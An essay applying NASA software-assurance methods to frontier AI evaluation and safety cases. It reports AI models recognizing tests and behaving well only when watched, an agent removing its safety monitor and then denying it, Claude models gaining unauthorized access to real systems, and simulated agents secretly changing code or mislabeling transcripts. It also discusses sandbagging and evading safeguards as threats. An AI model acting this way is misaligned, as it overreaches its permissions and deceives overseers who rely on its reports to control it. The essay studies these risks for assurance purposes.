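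Even with money and access, the auditors would have no agreed standard to apply. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature because AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop standards by arguing over it. Fairmont's analysts start with a written requirement and a list of tasks that NASA took decades to develop, while an auditor hired by December 31 will have the company's framework and whatever tests exist for models of this kind.

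## NASA's technical methods applied to frontier models

An auditor with no agreed standard for frontier models could start with the methods NASA already uses. Configuration control works with little adjustment. Structural coverage fails for the same reason it fails for a small neural network. The other methods can still produce useful evidence, but they support narrower claims than they would for ordinary software.

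| NASA practice | Does it carry over to a frontier model? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | With a changed meaning | Nobody can list all the model's functions, so analysts also have to find hazards by experiment |
| Configuration control | Unchanged | Weights, prompts, tools and test environments can all have recorded versions |
| Written requirements | With a changed meaning | Some rules are pass-or-fail, but others call for judgment |
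| Coverage | Structural coverage does not | Testers can count tested rules instead |
| Failure-rate testing | With a changed meaning | A result holds for one stated use, and only if the model behaves the same way in tests |
| Proof | Not for the model, but unchanged for the code around it | The models are too large, and nobody can state most of the properties mathematically |
| Runtime monitors | With a changed meaning | They have to judge text and actions, which have no simple physical limits |
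| Safety cases | Unchanged in form | The structure of the argument works, but the evidence is weaker |

### Hazard analysis

The solar array's analysts could list what the software must and must not do, but nobody can make such a list for a frontier model because its users keep finding new uses for it. Developers start from the outcomes they most want to prevent. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, AI-accelerated research, and misalignment in high-stakes settings. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims its developers did not intend.

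In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that cyberattacks were not among the core threats, although he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough. His view is supported by three incidents Anthropic had reported on July 30, in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. NASA's criteria for safety-critical software depend on whether the software can contribute to a hazard, even one that is not catastrophic.

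Experiments can reveal hazards that analysts would not think of. In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four failures of AI agents in high-stakes simulations: secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, coaching whistleblowers, and mislabeling transcripts to influence what happened later. An analyst might have predicted the fraud but probably not the mislabeling. A simulation can add a hazard to an analyst's list, but it can't show that the list is complete or how often the hazard would arise in real work.

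The tests can be hazardous, since testers may remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after its agents acted against real people during a test. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, before resuming most of its work around October 1, it restricted internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reconsidered how it designs tests and their environments.

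### Configuration control

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the three July incidents partly to a configuration error. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards in a third party's test environment, and the error gave them internet access. NASA ordinarily compares a test environment with an approved configuration before each run, and this check could have caught the error. It would not have corrected two problems Anthropic found in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

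Projects need to control more than the model's weights. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that users interact with a whole product, which includes custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. Memory is especially hard to control because it changes from one conversation to the next. Even if the weights are frozen, a user may interact with a system that was never tested in that state. Testers can still record the version of the memory feature and test it with sample memories.

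### What a tester can check in the Model Spec

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to written requirements is its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company reorganized it on October 29 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). None of these values is specific enough to test, but the Spec also contains narrower instructions. Some are hard rules that users and developers can't override. Most of the others are defaults that they can change (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

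In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and quoted many of the changes. The table gives possible tests for some of the Spec's old and new instructions.

| Instruction | What a tester can check | What it leaves to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Follow all applicable instructions unless a higher authority conflicts with them | Whether a model that must answer only in one haiku does so when a user asks for three | Whether a vague request conflicts with a rule at all |
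| Do not get around a prohibition by delegating | Whether the logs show another agent doing what the first could not | What counts as indirect action |
| Treat side effects as real, even in an apparent test | Whether behavior stays the same when testers add signs of a test | Which effects are side effects |
| Approach questions objectively | Whether users with different apparent opinions get the same facts | What an objective answer to a disputed question is |
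| Help users reflect on choices they may regret | Whether the model leaves the final decision to the user | When a warning helps and when it is paternalistic |

The haiku test is from a set that Guo and Wolfe (2026) published in March, before the revision, in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. They identified 225 clauses in the Spec and used AI to help write 596 short conversations, each testing one clause. At least one researcher reviewed each conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking then graded each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7.

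GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of the 596 conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent, which means GPT-5.4 Thinking failed in about 77. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they don't weight the clauses by importance. A harmless extra haiku counts as much as a broken hard rule, which might do harm. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, also graded its own answers. People checked the grading instructions against sample answers, but an independent verifier would still want a different grader.

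Each clause has fewer than three conversations on average. Even if a model passed all three, its failure rate on that clause could be as high as 63 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The tests are better evidence of traceability, since each one links to the clause it covers, but no record links a clause to the weights. NASA accepts a traceability chain with the same gap for software in Classes D and F, which include its payroll system.

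Parts of OpenAI's Model Spec are deliberately hard to test. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can say so but must not treat its prediction as the user's decision. This gives the model part of the work NASA calls validation. The solar array program would enforce its four-cycle limit even if the second command always arrived on the sixth cycle, whereas OpenAI wants a model to notice when an instruction defeats its own purpose. That would be useful, but a tester can no longer work out the correct behavior from the instruction alone.

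Examples could narrow the disagreement between graders. OpenAI aims for one reader to be able to write an answer that another would recognize as clearly acceptable or not. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give no guidance on difficult cases. Similarly, testing the rock detector only in bright sunlight would not show how it performs in harder conditions.

The Spec's short list of risks has also changed. The previous edition (OpenAI, 2025) treated misaligned goals and execution errors, such as a wrong medication dose, as separate risks with separate countermeasures. The new edition combines them as failures that originate with the model and adds a category for manipulation by third parties. Mowshowitz would keep all the distinctions, and hazard analysis supports this because an error like a wrong dose calls for better fact-checking, while a misaligned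 goal calls for tighter limits on what the model can do.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In March, it said it usually wrote the Spec to be up to three months ahead of the models. NASA allows unmet requirements at delivery only if the project has formally dealt with them. OpenAI could come close to this by publishing the clauses each model fails and naming who accepted the risk.

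### Coverage without an operational design domain

Guo and Wolfe's clauses suggest replacing structural coverage with the share of written rules that the tests exercise. Their public set covers all the policy sections for text, but not images or agents, which OpenAI measures with internal tests. The omission of agents is serious because they can change files, send messages and spend money.

The method also tests each clause separately, although many difficult cases involve a conflict between two clauses. The 225 clauses form 25,200 pairs. Most pairs will never conflict, but 596 conversations are too few to find all the pairs that do.

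The rock detector's single purpose determined the conditions in its operational design domain. A hospital, a software company and a student may all use the same frontier model weights for different purposes, and they would not agree on which conditions to include or which errors to tolerate.

Language also lacks a scale like degrees of sun angle. Changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous, and two requests with no words in common may mean the same thing. Even if engineers found suitable parameters, they would have to block requests outside the permitted range, but developers sell these models partly for their ability to handle requests that nobody planned for.

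A single deployment of a frontier model can have a defined domain. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude for one rover, with known types of images and one command language. Engineers could test that use with thousands of simulated routes and count how many the rover's drivers would reject. That failure rate would apply only to planning routes on Mars.

### Tests that a model can recognize

Engineers can infer a system's failure rate in use from test results only if they assume that it behaves the same way in testing and in use. This assumption is safer for a rock detector, which cannot tell that a picture belongs to a test set, than for a frontier model, which may detect that a company in a test scenario seems invented or that an opportunity to cheat is too convenient.

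Anthropic had this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behavior in Anthropic's usual tests fell to zero. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

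That figure is not a reliable estimate of behavior in use either. The researchers suppressed the awareness only partially, and changing a model's internal activity may affect its behavior in other ways. But the experiment shows that the score of zero was misleading.

Suppose a model recognizes a share *r* of the tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves at a rate *m* when it does not suspect a test:

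measured rate = (1 − *r*) × *m*

If *r* is 95 percent and *m* is 8 percent, the measured rate is 0.4 percent. In real use, where the model suspects nothing, it would misbehave 20 times as often. (The 95 percent is invented.)

More realistic tests help, as they do with any distribution shift, but a more capable model may detect smaller differences between a test and real work, so the tests have to keep improving. The Spec's new rule that models should treat side effects as real, even when a task looks like a test, would reduce the problem if models followed it. Testers can't confirm that a model follows the rule from tests it recognizes, because they would see good behavior whether or not it does. Mowshowitz also asks why the rule covers only side effects and not all the effects of an action.

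Once a model completes nearly every task in a test, its score no longer shows how much more it could do, even if the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. According to an article on Webull, in August Anthropic became less confident in its assessment of automated research because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate in this way.

### Proof

The largest language models are far too big for current verification tools. Another obstacle is that nobody can write "does not assist fraud" as a mathematical condition on a model's output.

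Engineers can still prove properties of the ordinary software around a model. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists research on how language models are making formal verification feasible at a much larger scale. Engineers could prove, for example, that a sandbox, a closed environment in which an agent runs, blocks every connection to an address outside an approved list. If someone put the wrong address on the list, the proof would still be correct but the agent could reach that address, so engineers would also need configuration control.

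### Monitors

A drone's monitor is easy to verify because it makes a simple comparison between a distance and a limit. An AI agent's monitor may have to classify a change to a program as a repair or sabotage, and there is no formula for that as there is for braking distance. Some of Anthropic's blocking controls are classifiers, which are themselves learned models and lack the simplicity of a drone's monitor.

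In its August report, Anthropic distinguishes these blocking controls from monitoring that reviews an agent's activity afterwards. A later review may be enough if engineers can undo a bad change to a program. It can't prevent harm from an irreversible action, such as publishing stolen data, so Anthropic assesses the two kinds of threat separately. The choice of backup also depends on the task. Stopping a chatbot is usually safe, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them unusable.

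Runtime assurance assumes that the untrusted component can't alter its monitor. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Engineers can address much of this problem with ordinary methods, by running the monitor on a system the agent has no permission to change. The harder problem is deciding what the monitor should look for.

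### Evidence that flight networks lack

Frontier models offer some kinds of evidence that flight networks do not. Many write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, so a monitor may be able to detect a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. The F-15's engineers had no such record when they traced the pilot's oscillation to one weight.

Developers also have far more data from real use. If a model handled a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, it would take about 43 minutes to collect the 3 million failure-free trials needed to support a failure rate below 1 in 1 million. These trials come from actual users, so they largely avoid the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. NASA already accepts a product's history as part of the evidence for commercial operating systems.

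Usage data supports such a claim only if someone can recognize each failure and the conversations are reasonably independent. If thousands of people ask for the same recipe, each additional conversation adds little evidence. The data is also collected after release, when a failure may already have done harm, and it describes the current model rather than its successor. It is strong evidence about common, visible errors but weak evidence about rare catastrophes or new kinds of attack.

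Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It adds that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

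Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could make up for some of this loss. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and has found internal thoughts that do not appear in the model's output. In principle, such methods could also connect concepts in the requirements to patterns inside a network, a link that NASA's Ames researchers hoped for.

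Researchers are not close to a complete account of how a frontier model works. Lindsey's team has shifted much of its effort from that goal to safety work that could have an effect immediately or within 18 months. Nanda and colleagues described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Anthropic already uses interpretability tools in some of its monitors, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defense.

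Tools that read a model's internal activity provide stronger assurance evidence when they find a problem than when they find none. Researchers used Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to overturn a passing score, and they could confirm the finding by watching the model's behavior change. When a tool finds no problem, it may have missed the relevant activity or translated it incorrectly.

### Anthropic's safety case

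Anthropic has published some of the most detailed safety cases for frontier models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run released in October 2025 with an internal review and one by METR. The report concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. The sabotage argument in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) began with expectations based on earlier models and training, followed by tests of the model's alignment.

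The August report bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, which in shortened form are:

1. The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that is present everywhere but still unknown is very unlikely.
4. Unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts should do little harm.
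5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown, pervasive misalignment.
7. The analysis of threats is sufficient.
8. The risk that someone deliberately made the models misaligned is low.

This has the structure of a NASA assurance case, with smaller claims and evidence under most of the main claims. For claim 3, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, its attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It concludes "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" from each source, and "very unlikely" from all four combined. Combining the sources this way is reasonable only if the same mistake does not affect several of them.

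Claim 1 is the weakest step because so much else depends on it. A model that could hide its abilities and intentions might pass the alignment tests behind claim 3 and evade the safeguards in claims 5 and 6. This concealment would be a shared cause of failure, like the ice that could both jam the hinge switch and interfere with the camera.

Suppose experience with earlier models leaves a 10 percent chance of severe misalignment. An aligned model always passes the alignment tests, and a misaligned one passes 10 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance of misalignment is:

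(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1.1 percent

If safeguards then stop 70 percent of misaligned models, the remaining risk is about 0.3 percent. But if a misaligned model could pass every test and evade every safeguard, the risk would still be 10 percent, about 30 times as high. (The numbers are invented.)

Testers can't easily rule out this possibility, because a model with strong covert capabilities could do badly on purpose on tests of them. Anthropic acknowledges four main limitations of its argument, including that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and may be more aware of evaluations than it has detected.

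The report includes Claude's review of its argument. This review may catch mistakes, but it can't serve as an independent check, since a misaligned model could approve a flawed case. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an outside review but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report. METR's later review covered the separate section on automated research.

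Standards for this kind of evidence may come later. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) reports that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing its risks. The institute plans to help developers establish best practices that could later inform formal standards, but it does not intend to impose requirements.

A safety case also becomes outdated as models change. The evidence in Anthropic's August report ends on July 15, 2026, before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2. That model is better at solving problems without written reasoning, which is directly relevant to claim 1, so Anthropic can't rely on the August evidence alone to support the claim for the newer model.
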